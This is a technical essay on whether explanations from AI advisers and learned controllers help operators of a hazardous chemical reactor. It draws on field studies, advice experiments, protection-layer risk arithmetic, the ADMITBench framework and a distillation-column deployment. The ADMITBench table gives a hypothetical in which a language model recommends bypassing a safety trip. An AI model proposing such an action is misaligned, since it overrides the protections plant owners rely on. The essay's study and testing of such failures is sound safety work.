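An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the reactor's operator decide what to do. When the adviser warns of a runaway, the operator, who is responsible for the reactor, has minutes to judge whether the warning is right and choose an action. The main argument for explanations is that they let the operator do more than obey or ignore the warning. The operator can compare the reason on the screen with the instruments and perhaps recognise a warning that comes from a failed sensor.

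Explanations could also make an operator's response slower or worse, because they take time to read and a convincing reason may make a wrong warning harder to reject. According to Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a human overseer may not reduce the risk enough and can add risk. Only experiments with people can settle whether explanations help more than they harm, and few have taken place in control rooms.

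### What ABB's researchers expected in 2021

Kotriwala and colleagues argued for explanations in five theses, which they said still needed empirical validation. They expected plants to reject AI that came without explanations, because operators sometimes lose confidence in model-predictive control and switch it off. They thought operators mostly needed explanations of single predictions, since a person would usually still make the decision. They also wanted explanations to suit the user's situation and wanted experts to be able to correct the model.

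Their thesis about the choice of explanation method matters most for the reactor. They argue that an explanation should let the user check the output and choose the right action, often with little time. A developer therefore has to consider how long the explanation takes to compute and to understand. Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured the time people take to understand an explanation. They also cited research in which more transparency made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

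### Field studies in mining, paper making and power generation

The EXPLAIN project tested explanations with operators between 2022 and 2025. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of a forecasting dashboard with eight control room operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. The mine's model predicted copper concentration in the flotation process, and the mill's predicted Kappa, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp. The dashboard showed the forecast, how important each sensor was to it, and how accurate past forecasts had been. For safety reasons, the operators used it in a room away from the running process.

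Most of them wrongly believed that the model itself adjusted the important variables to improve the result. Those who knew less about AI commonly assumed that an important sensor caused the predicted change, and then could not understand why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Some read the ranges that showed past accuracy as limits the process should stay within. The importance table did have one practical use, directing operators to certain sensors first.

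Either of the first two misunderstandings could be dangerous at the reactor. An operator who believes the adviser will correct the cooling may wait instead of acting. An operator who reads the listed signals as causes may investigate the reactor temperature when the actual fault is a stopped coolant pump, because attribution methods can rank a symptom above its cause.

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered a forecast with a piece of paper and asked each of the same operators to predict it using the explanations. Only two of seven operators in pulp making and two of six in flotation relied on the explanations, although these group sizes do not match the paper's list of participants. The others looked at the sensors they use every day. This is a sensible way for an experienced operator to predict a process, but it means that the explanations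 contributed little. All eight flotation operators also had trouble finding information, and the dashboard left out sensors they normally consult.

Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, interviewed five operators in the control room of a paper mill where an earlier explainable interface had failed. The operators wanted brief, direct messages and did not want to spend much time on the system. They also wanted to see that it used their feedback. One suggested that the system should ask a question back or propose something to do.

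The EXPLAIN project's German final report, *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz für die Industrie*, describes a September 2023 workshop with five power station operators, ranging from trainee to long-serving employee. They considered explained anomaly alerts helpful for narrowing down faults, but did not want AI to intervene on its own. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, a paper from the same work, notes that this task can mean watching hundreds of signals across several screens. The final report's summary states that explanations significantly increased trust and efficiency, but gives no figures for either.

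These studies are useful for designing a screen, but they do not show whether explanations lead to better decisions, because none compared operators who had explanations with operators who did not. They also involved much slower processes, since an adjustment in pulp making can take several hours to show its effect. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends comparisons with past situations, especially where time is not critical. It also reports that operators often do not separate the model's quality from the explanation's. An operator who has seen several sensible explanations may therefore trust the next warning more than the model's record justifies. More recently, *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, describes work on displays that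 combine sensor importance with counterfactuals.

### Experiments with AI advice

The experiment closest to the reactor used a simulated formaldehyde plant. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. The first group had a basic alarm system. The second group's system filtered out non-critical alarms, the third group also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI support. The AI detected the fault early, showed participants what could happen and listed the recovery steps.

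Two of the three test faults affected the pressure in a methanol tank. In these, the group with AI reacted faster, recovered faster and performed better overall than the group with filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third fault, the control of a cooling circuit failed, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The AI did not significantly change the share of participants whose reactor reached its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.176). Filtering the alarms reduced that share when Amazu and colleagues compared the first two groups (p = 0.034), but each comparison between groups involved about 30 tests, so one or two results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

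The experiment tested the AI support as a whole, so it cannot show how much the explanatory part of the messages contributed. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation. It used the same simulator with 47 participants and reports lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with AI support. The paper also summarises a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a system that helped identify the right procedure reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. These experiments show that good advice can help people in a control room, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

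The best evidence on how professionals respond to wrong advice comes from aviation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 airline and other professional pilots to choose an alternate airport after an emergency. Eight pilots had no AI, and three groups of eight each used a different version of an AI assistant. All three versions highlighted the criteria an airport barely met in yellow and those it failed in red, so pilots could see reasons as well as results. In the test of over-reliance, one of the eight pilots without AI chose the airport they should have avoided, compared with six, four and three in the groups with AI. With groups this small, chance could easily produce any of these differences except the one between one and six. Because every version showed reasons, the study does not show whether pilots using the AI would have done better or worse without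 those reasons.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared ways of presenting the same kind of AI advice to about 95 people making tutoring decisions, some of them tutors and the others recruited online. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion were wrong more often than people who saw none, whether the suggestion was a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted passages. With the label alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the online participants on 75.5%. With reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly, so expertise no longer gave the tutors a clear advantage.

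*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that written explanations barely changed how much people relied on the AI, and that people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Stating how certain the AI was helped more. In the literature that Zhang and colleagues review in their pilot study, explanations also led to blind trust in several experiments, even among experts, though one experiment showed that they can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. Displaying the model's confidence has repeatedly improved decisions, but only if the model is right about as often as its confidence implies. This would be hard to check for the reactor model, because there has probably never been a real runaway to compare its confidence with.

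Operators' approval does not show that they make good decisions either. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more related to the AI, a measure that included trust, followed its wrong advice more often (r = 0.22) but were also more accurate overall (r = 0.26). Both correlations are weak. They are compatible if the AI is usually right, because a user who trusts it will then usually be right too, but will repeat its mistakes. In a hazardous plant, those rare mistakes may matter more than overall accuracy.

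An experiment would have to be large to detect an effect that matters for the reactor. Suppose explanations raise the operator's failure rate from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 people with explanations and 200 without. The formaldehyde experiment had about 21 in each group and the pilot study eight. If an experiment that small finds no significant harm, the owner cannot conclude that explanations are harmless.

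*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Designers can give people more information about the AI, such as explanations or its certainty, or they can make people consider the evidence themselves, for instance by withholding the AI's recommendation until the user has made an initial decision. The second kind reduces over-reliance, but users dislike it, and at the reactor it would take time. Designers can also support the operator before anything goes wrong. Some of the pilots had a display that showed possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. The reactor's equivalent would be a permanent display of the heat the feed could have released and the heat the jacket has removed. An operator who has followed the difference between the two throughout the shift would have less to work out when the warning comes.

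### Twelve minutes to stop the feed

Suppose the reactor's operator has 12 minutes after the alarm to stop the feed before a runaway becomes unavoidable. The automatic trip should have acted before then. But the owner counts the operator as a separate layer of protection, so the operator has to be able to prevent the runaway even if the trip fails.

The times below are illustrative and given in minutes and seconds. The last column shows a case where the cooling pump has stopped but the explanation gives the stirrer motor as the cause, and the operator first sends a colleague to check the motor.

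| Step | Quiet shift | Alarm flood | Alarm flood and misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and display the explanation | 0:02 | 0:02 | 0:02 |
| Notice the warning | 0:30 | 3:00 | 3:00 |
| Read the explanation and decide | 1:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Check the wrong equipment and decide again | – | – | 6:00 |
| Stop the feed and confirm that the flow is zero | 1:30 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Total | 3:02 | 7:02 | 13:02 |
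| Time left | 8:58 | 4:58 | 1:02 too late |

Computing time hardly matters here. A language model that took 15 seconds to write its text would break the 2-second requirement but still leave plenty of time. The operator loses most time by noticing the warning late and checking the wrong equipment. Filtering alarms would help the operator notice the warning sooner, which fits the result from the formaldehyde simulator.

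The owner can remove the second delay with a rule that the operator stops the feed first and investigates afterwards. The misleading explanation then does no harm before the deadline, and the total returns to 7:02. This works because stopping the feed is the right first response to every cause the adviser can report. When every explanation leads to the same action, reading one first can only delay that action or lead the operator not to take it. The explanation becomes useful a few minutes later, when the operator has to decide whether to restore the cooling or restart the stirrer.

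An owner who thinks too many batches are lost to false warnings may let the operator check one instrument on the console before acting, within a fixed time such as one minute. The owner should not allow an inspection on the plant floor.

### The effect on risk

If misleading explanations raise the operator's PFD from 0.1 to 0.2, the runaway frequency becomes:

0.1 cooling failures per year × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0001 per year

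This is twice the tolerable frequency of 0.00005. The trip would need a PFD of 0.0025 instead of 0.005 to compensate. It would still be a SIL 2 function, so an assessor who checked only the SIL would miss the change.

If operators always fail after a misleading explanation and otherwise fail one time in ten, their probability of failure on demand (PFD) doubles to 0.2 when about one explanation in nine is misleading. If they fail half the time after a misleading explanation, the PFD reaches 0.2 when one in four is misleading. Nobody has measured how often plant operators fail after misleading explanations, so the owner has to find this rate in drills.

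### When operator response earns credit

Rausand's four conditions for a protection layer also apply to an operator with an adviser: one particular event, independence, dependability and regular checks.

The operating procedure has to link the runaway warning to one action and a time limit. The operator must also have the authority to stop the feed without asking a manager. If operators expect to be blamed for a lost batch, some will call a manager anyway, and the time limit doesn't allow for a call.

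Independence is harder to achieve than it looks, because the operator and the trip can share valves as well as sensors. Suppose stuck feed valves account for half of the trip's PFD, or 0.0025, and the operator's stop button closes those same valves. When they stick, the operator's response makes no difference. The runaway frequency is then:

0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.0025) = 0.000275 per year

This frequency is more than five times the tolerable one, even with a perfect adviser and an alert crew. The operator therefore needs a separate way to stop the feed, such as switching off the feed pump, and the drills should include it.

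The owner can show dependability with timed drills on a simulator. If operators succeed in all of 29 independent drills, an assessor can be 95% confident that they fail less than one time in ten. If they fail once, the same confidence requires 46 drills. These numbers are manageable, but the drills have to resemble the real event. Crews who expect a drill will notice the alarm sooner than a crew at four in the morning. Some drills should take place during an alarm flood, and wrong explanations should appear at least as often as the model produces them in testing. The owner should also run a separate set of drills with only wrong explanations, because a good overall success rate could hide that operators nearly always fail when the explanation is wrong.

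If the alarm and the adviser both run in a basic process control system, IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction the owner can claim to a factor of ten. The owner therefore cannot claim a PFD below 0.1, however rarely operators fail in drills.

To keep the credit, the owner has to repeat the drills with new staff and at regular intervals. If the evidence is missing, the assessor should refuse the credit, and the reactor then needs a SIL 3 trip.

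### Judging the proposed action separately

The adviser so far only warns and gives reasons. A language model could also recommend what to do, but it may diagnose the fault correctly and still propose a dangerous action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing such recommendations. It is a draft white paper published in August, written by the company Refiant with researchers from Imperial College London.

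ADMITBench gives a language model a scenario with the plant's state, alarms, procedures and information on which sensors are reliable. Software converts the model's answer into a record that includes the proposed action, the diagnosis and the evidence. The benchmark then assesses the record with fixed rules and plant simulations, rather than using a second language model as the main judge. It reports the quality of the diagnosis separately from whether the action is acceptable.

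Each test gives the model one of three levels of authority. These levels are unrelated to the usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469, although they share some labels.

- A0, advisory: the model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but may not issue a direct instruction to operate the plant.
- A1, supervised: it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, if the procedure's conditions are met.
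- A2, constrained autonomous: it may propose actions from a predefined set within fixed operating limits.

A version of the reactor's adviser that proposed stopping the feed would need A1. The model's authority can decrease during an episode, for instance when sensors become unreliable, but model output that describes the situation as urgent cannot increase it.

The record then has to pass five gates. The failures in the table are illustrations for the reactor.

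| Gate | Question | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid for this plant? | It names a valve that the reactor does not have. |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, valid and consistent with the plant's state? | It relies on a coolant flow meter that the scenario marks as faulty. |
| T2 | Does the model understand the hazard well enough to justify the action, or else pass the decision upward? | It treats a loss of cooling as a product quality problem. |
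| T3 | Do the authority level and the procedure allow the action? | It recommends bypassing the trip. |
| T4 | Does the plant stay within acceptable limits for a set period afterwards? | It recommends a six-minute inspection that lets the deadline pass. |

A record that fails any of these gates receives no overall score, so a persuasive explanation cannot compensate for a forbidden action. For records that pass, stage T5 then ranks how useful the actions are. T6 keeps an audit trail and does not affect the verdict. A recommendation to check, wait or escalate can pass if the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. The model can therefore give an acceptable answer without identifying the exact cause, which suits a reactor where the first response is always to stop the feed.

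Misra and colleagues provide two simulated plants. One is a continuous stirred-tank reactor with a cooling jacket, similar to the running example except that it does not work in batches. The other is a distillation column, which includes a case where the model lacks the authority to act and has to escalate. The same project created both plants, and the draft does not yet report results for any language model. A test on the larger Tennessee Eastman process is planned but has not been run.

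ADMITBench does not certify models, and its developers state that a good result is not permission to use a model in a plant. Its verdicts also depend on the rules engineers write for the plant. If they leave the 12-minute deadline out of the reactor's profile, a recommendation to inspect the stirrer first could pass every gate. The framework does not test operators, so Misra and colleagues call for separate studies of automation bias and alarm fatigue. They also call for operator training and the usual analysis of protection layers.

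## What are explanations for when the output drives an actuator?

Suppose the owner lets a learned controller set the reactor's feed and cooling valves every few seconds, rather than only advise. Nobody reads an explanation before a valve moves, so an explanation cannot stop a wrong move. Protection has to come from equipment that reacts to the controller's commands or the reactor's state. Explanations are still useful to people with more time, such as the engineers who design the system, the assessor who approves it and the investigators who examine an incident.

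### Explanations and levels of autonomy

The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) made an early attempt to match explanations to a system's autonomy. It comes from DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme, and its contributors work mainly in aviation, rail and car making. The table applies the paper's three levels to the reactor.

| Level of autonomy | Reactor example | What the explanation should provide |
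|---|---|---|
| A person monitors the decisions and can overrule them | The operator follows each valve move | The reason for the decision or, when time is short, the input responsible for it |
| The system can hand control to a person | The controller gives up control when conditions are unfamiliar | The situation, the reason for the handover and the actions available |
| The system is fully autonomous | The controller sets the valves and nobody needs to intervene | After a failure, its root cause and the conditions in which it could recur |

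At a handover, the operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic. Delseny and colleagues think explaining it could even be counterproductive, because the operator has to react quickly. A fully autonomous system needs strong guarantees before deployment, and explanations mainly support the analysis after a failure. Delseny and colleagues also caution that nobody could yet guarantee accurate explanations of learned models or prove that a given explanation was correct.

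The reactor's controller falls between the last two levels. An operator can switch it off but cannot judge a command that takes effect within a second.

### What engineers can learn before start-up

Suppose the engineers trained the controller on a simulator in which the stirrer motor draws little current only when the mixture is thin. Thin mixtures lose heat easily, so the controller learned to feed reactants faster at low current. In the real plant, the current also drops when the coupling between motor and stirrer breaks, so the controller would feed fastest when nothing is mixing the reactants.

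An attribution method applied to the feed command would show that motor current strongly influences it, and a process engineer would see the danger. The engineers could add broken couplings to the simulator and retrain the model, but the new model might have other faults. They could also add a supervisor function that closes the feed valve whenever the current falls below a fixed minimum. This protects the reactor whatever the model has learned, and such a safeguard is probably the most valuable result an explanation can have in closed-loop control.

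However, an explanation covers only the cases that engineers examine. If no test batch includes a low motor current, the attribution for motor current may be close to zero, hiding the controller's dependence on it. Engineers therefore still have to work through the hazard analysis and ask what the controller would do in each deviation.

Explanations can also support approval by helping the assessor understand the design better. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) rated four explanation techniques against four activities in safety software development, and none fully supported any of them. LIME partially helped with examining the inside of the model. CORELS, which produces lists of readable rules, partially helped with this, with specifying requirements, and with checking the design against them. None helped with managing the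 quality of the learning process. The ratings are two car software specialists' judgement, but they suggest that an assessor should treat explanations as one contribution among several.

### Back-up controllers and limits on actions

Clause 10.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes several architectures for keeping a system safe when its AI component fails, and engineers can combine them. One is a back-up function without AI. A monitor supervises the AI and switches to a conventional controller or cuts the power if it detects a dangerous condition. At the reactor, the monitor could close the feed valve and return the cooling to the ordinary temperature controller. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) examines similar monitor and back-up patterns, which aircraft designers used long before machine learning.

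The switch has to happen while the back-up can still reach a safe state. This is difficult at the reactor, because the conventional controller cannot remove reactant already in the vessel.

Another architecture limits what the AI may do. Simple limits on the output can be so tight that the controller just reproduces the limiter's behavior, and using AI brings no benefit. They also work poorly for slow systems, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the state of the plant. For such systems, the clause suggests barrier functions, formulas from control theory that define a region the plant cannot leave as long as the supervisor intervenes at its edge.

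A simplified barrier for the severe version of the reactor shows how this works. T is the temperature in °C, and f is the share of the second reactant's full charge that is in the vessel but has not reacted. The full charge would heat the mixture by 225 degrees, and the vessel's limit is 120 °C:

margin = 120 − (T + 225 × f)

Once the feed is closed, the reaction lowers f and raises T by a matching amount, so their sum in the formula does not grow, even without cooling, provided nothing else heats the vessel. A supervisor that closes the feed before the margin reaches zero therefore keeps the mixture below 120 °C, whatever the controller commands.

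At 80 °C with 10% of the charge unreacted, the margin is 17.5 degrees. Suppose the controller lowers the temperature to 70 °C because the product is purer there. The reaction is slower at 70 °C, so unreacted material builds up to 25%. The sum is then 70 + 56.25 = 126.25 °C, so a loss of cooling could take the mixture above its limit.

No sensor measures f directly, so the supervisor has to estimate it from the amount fed and the heat removed. An error of five percentage points in that estimate changes the margin by about 11 degrees. The engineers therefore need to close the feed well before the calculated margin reaches zero. Still, they can review this formula line by line, which they cannot do with the controller.

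### Redundancy and unfamiliar inputs

A third option is to run several AI models and combine their outputs, for example by majority vote. Identical copies would make the same mistakes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends using diverse models. Different teams can build them, with different training data, sensors, hardware or types of AI. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* describes software that runs diverse versions of a model so that neither a hardware fault nor a single wrong prediction causes a failure.

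The benefit of voting depends on how often the models are wrong in the same situations. Suppose each of three networks is wrong in 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong, and so the vote is wrong, in about 0.03% of situations. If one-tenth of each network's errors affect all three at once, the vote is wrong in about 0.12%, four times as often. Three networks trained on the same reactor simulator could easily share that many errors, because they all inherit the simulator's errors.

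Explanations may help engineers check whether redundant networks share a cause of failure. The technical report allows an analytical argument that they do not, taking the networks' explainability into account, but says that simulations should also support the argument. If attributions show that all three networks depend on one flow meter, the engineers have found a common cause, but networks with different attributions may still share errors from the simulator.

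All these architectures work better if the system can detect inputs unlike its training data. Checking each signal against its normal range can miss such inputs. A temperature of 65 °C is normal while the crew heats the reactor, and a high feed rate is normal later, but the training batches never contained both together. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends methods that consider combinations of signals and how they change over time. It also warns against relying on the model's own confidence, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Statistical detectors can fail too. Delseny and colleagues cite research in which a model built to recognise its training data assigned high probability to data from elsewhere.

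### Tests in simulated cars and spacecraft

The available test results for these architectures come from transport and space, not from process plants. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, put a monitor around a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector failed 31 times without giving any sign. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

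In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but on a road the rule would need an independent sensor to identify them. The monitor missed 2 of 31 failures, a rate of about 0.065, which is 13 times the PFD that the reactor's trip needs. A monitor of this quality can reduce the number of demands on the trip but could not replace it.

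The European project SAFEXPLAIN combined several of these measures between 2022 and 2025. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an entry in the European Commission's research database, describes architectures for three degrees of AI involvement. The AI can add information relevant to safety, intervene in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. The project's software also checks whether a prediction deserves trust, by asking three questions:

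- Do the inputs differ from the training data?
- Can the model give a reliable answer even when the inputs are familiar?
- Do the inputs contain enough information for an answer?

For the reactor, a new recipe would fail the first check, and a missing flow reading could fail the last.

The main demonstration described in insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) is a spacecraft docking with a satellite. The AI estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images, and this estimate influences the docking decision but does not determine it alone. *SAFEXPLAIN*, by AIKO, the partner that led the space case, calls this design Safety Pattern 2 and says it combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. In a live simulation, AIKO introduced sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances of the model. The diagnostics detected all of them, while a safety control module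 kept assessing whether docking was feasible. AIKO does not give the number of trials or the rate of false alarms, so the demonstration shows only that the diagnostics can detect faults their builders chose.

The car in SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) also drove in a simulator. Fixed rules combined the detections and decided when to brake, and a separate supervision program monitored the quality of perception. For trains, AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* suggests that explainability could add diagnosis to redundant safety systems. If two networks disagree, for instance, software could compare their attributions to check whether one depends on a faulty sensor. A machine could use this kind of explanation in time, though the project has not published figures showing that it works.

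### Does a good trip make explanations unnecessary?

An owner might argue that nobody needs to explain the controller, because an independent trip will stop any runaway it causes. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the engineering basis for this argument, which is that a developer can treat a learned component as not safety-related if the safety monitor is sufficiently independent of it, but the monitor must then meet the SIL instead. The argument is strong because the trip's PFD does not depend on how the controller works, and an explanation would not make the trip more reliable.

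But the controller, like the production optimiser, can change how often the trip has to act. Suppose it learns to save cooling water by keeping the cooling system close to its capacity. Disturbances that the system used to absorb now overwhelm it, and cooling upsets rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The operator still stops nine out of ten, and the trip still has a PFD of 0.005:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00015 runaways a year

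The runaway frequency is three times the tolerable frequency, although the trip is unchanged and would pass every test. To compensate, the trip would need a PFD of about 0.0017, which is still within SIL 2.

The owner is unlikely to notice the change quickly. Even at 0.3 upsets a year, there is a 22% chance that the first five years pass without any. The trip would face a demand only about once in 33 years. An analysis of the controller could reveal the problem earlier, for example if attributions show that it reduces the cooling flow whenever water is expensive. The engineers could then require the controller to keep some cooling capacity in reserve. If this prevents nine out of ten of the added upsets, upsets fall to 0.12 a year and the runaway frequency to 0.00006 a year. That is still slightly too high, so the owner would also need a somewhat better trip.

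The controller can also put the reactor in a state where a working trip is not enough. At 70 °C with 25% of the charge unreacted, closing the feed does not keep the mixture below 120 °C after a loss of cooling. If the reactor spends 5% of its time in such states and cooling fails 0.1 times a year, the limit is at risk 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 times a year, which is 100 times the tolerable runaway frequency. Neither a more reliable trip nor an operator who stops the feed would reduce this, because closing the feed is the wrong action in those states.

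The owner can solve both problems without explaining the model, by having the supervisor enforce the margin on unreacted material and by assuming a pessimistic demand rate. At one upset a year, with the same operator credit, the trip needs a PFD of 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. This costs more, but the proof no longer depends on understanding a neural network. A trip therefore makes explanations unnecessary only if the owner has bounded both the demand rate and the states the controller can produce. Explanations help the owner find the right bounds, which fixed equipment must then enforce.

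### Shared sensors and other common causes

The calculation also assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently. Suppose both use the same temperature sensor, and it drifts until it reads 25 degrees too low. The controller keeps the reading at 80 °C, so the mixture is at 105 °C. The trip should close the feed at 100 °C, but with this sensor it closes it only when the mixture reaches 125 °C. The same fault has brought the reactor closer to danger and kept the trip from acting, and the operator's screen shows the same wrong reading.

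If the sensor fails in this way 0.002 times a year and each failure ends in a runaway, there will be 0.002 runaways a year, or 40 times the tolerable frequency. With a separate sensor, the trip would act on the true temperature and fail only five times in a thousand. This fault would then add no more than 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.00001 runaways a year.

A conventional controller on a shared sensor has the same weakness, but a learned controller usually reads more signals, so it is more likely to share one with the trip. The engineers should identify shared signals from the wiring diagrams, not from attributions, because a signal that hardly affects the controller in normal batches may dominate its output when the signal fails.

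A controller and its monitor can fail from the same cause even if they use separate sensors. They may run on one computer, depend on one power supply or have learned from the same simulated batches. Morikawa and Matsubara call for a comprehensive analysis of common causes and cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's. At the reactor, for example, a faulty controller could flood the plant network with messages and delay the signal that triggers the monitor.

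### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials (formerly part of JSR), has used a learned controller in closed loop since 2022. The controller, supplied by the automation company Yokogawa, operates two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

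The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Delseny and colleagues excluded this method from their white paper. At Yokkaichi, the program learned on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies then checked it against live data and past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators manually entered the recommendations they accepted.

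Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that rule-based limits constrain the controller's commands, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

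The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation over the following year, through temperature changes of about 40 °C, with 40% less steam than under manual control. Sakura reported more than four years in total without problems caused by the model.

The companies have published much less about explanation. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" among the benefits but does not describe a method. Control Global adds that engineers retrained the model if its behaviour was difficult to explain, but does not say how they judged this. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff later saw such moves as a source of new know-how.

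This deployment is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a chemical plant for years with conventional protection in place. It is weaker evidence about safety, because all the accounts come from the companies involved or from sponsored coverage. None compares the number of alarms or interlock actions before and after the change, which an owner would need to calculate the demand rate. The controller's task was to keep a level steady, so the results may not apply to a reactor that can run away.

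### Reconstructing an incident

As with the adviser, investigators of a closed-loop incident need the recorded inputs and the exact model version. The published history of the Yokkaichi model is ambiguous. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but later described a new version that began operating after a shutdown in April 2022. The two accounts may be compatible, but an investigator would need to know which version was running on a given day.

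The record must also include what the supervisor did. Suppose the log shows that the reactor's feed valve was 60% open, but the controller had commanded 80% and the supervisor had reduced it. An explanation of why the model output 60% would be wrong, because the model output 80%. The system therefore has to record the controller's command, any limit that changed it, which controller was active and the valve's actual position.

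Yang and Wang's monitor creates part of such a record automatically. When the AI breaks a rule, the monitor stores the rule, the size of the violation and the signals involved, and suggests a repair. Its output can also start a detailed attribution on the same data. Investigators would know from the record which few seconds to examine, but only for incidents in which the AI broke a predefined rule.

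With the recorded inputs, investigators can apply the reset test to a single command. They cannot replay the rest of the incident this way, because each valve move affects later readings. Suppose they correct a false temperature reading at 02:10 and the model then chooses a lower feed rate. The recorded readings from 02:11 onwards still come from a reactor that received the higher feed. To find out whether the correct reading would have prevented the runaway, they need to run the model with a simulated reactor that responds to its commands.

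Delseny and colleagues stress that an explanation should also establish the scope of the failure, which is harder than finding its immediate cause. If the controller fed too fast because the motor current was low, investigators must find out with which temperatures, fill levels and recipes it would do so again. They can vary these conditions in the simulation and add the dangerous combinations to the tests for the next version. If the developer retrains the model to correct the fault, Morikawa and Matsubara expect the whole system to need validation again.

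## How can explanations serve as evidence in a safety case?

An attribution that reveals that a reactor controller depends on motor current is immediately useful to engineers. The assessor who later reads the safety case also needs to know which claim the attribution supports and how strongly.

A safety case can use explanations of a model's output as evidence for a claim about the model, such as "the adviser recognises a loss of cooling from the fall in heat removal". It can also make a claim about explainability itself, such as "the operator gets an accurate reason for each warning in time to use it". The evidence for that kind of claim consists of faithfulness tests and trials with operators.

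The claim that an adviser works soundly can be true without the claim that operators receive accurate explanations from it, and vice versa. A process engineer may study attributions and conclude that the adviser works soundly, even though no operator ever sees them. Operators may receive accurate explanations from an adviser that misses half of all cooling failures.

### Explainability as a claim to prove

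*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for the second role, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. "Interpretable" here covers both models that people can follow directly and models that need a separate explanation method. The person writing a safety case first asks why the project needs interpretability, then fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context.

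The main claim depends on explanations being produced by the right method and given in the right format and context, where context means time, setting and audience. The method must explain the right thing and be faithful enough. Most of the evidence for the reactor's adviser can come from the tests in its explanation requirement.

| Part of the pattern | Claim for the reactor's adviser | Evidence |
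|---|---|---|
| Method: type | The method explains single warnings, because the operator decides about one warning at a time | Description of the method |
| Method: faithfulness | At least 95% of explanations are faithful | Reset test on 93 warnings, with no more than one failure |
| Time | The explanation appears within 2 seconds | Delay measured under the heaviest alarm load |
| Setting | The explanation appears on the reactor console | Inspection of the control room |
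| Audience | The explanation reaches the operator on shift | Operating procedure |
| Format | The operator can identify the right equipment from it | At least 108 correct answers in 120 trials |

The pattern makes gaps easy to find. For example, if a supplier's attribution method runs only on the developer's computer, the claim about setting fails, however faithful the method is.

Ward and Habli require evidence both that users find an explanation satisfying and that it is faithful. They also cite research showing that high-fidelity explanations can still mislead. Such explanations may not capture causes, quite different explanations may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input may change the explanation. An assessor who has accepted the reset test should therefore also ask whether the named signals stay the same when the readings change by no more than normal sensor noise.

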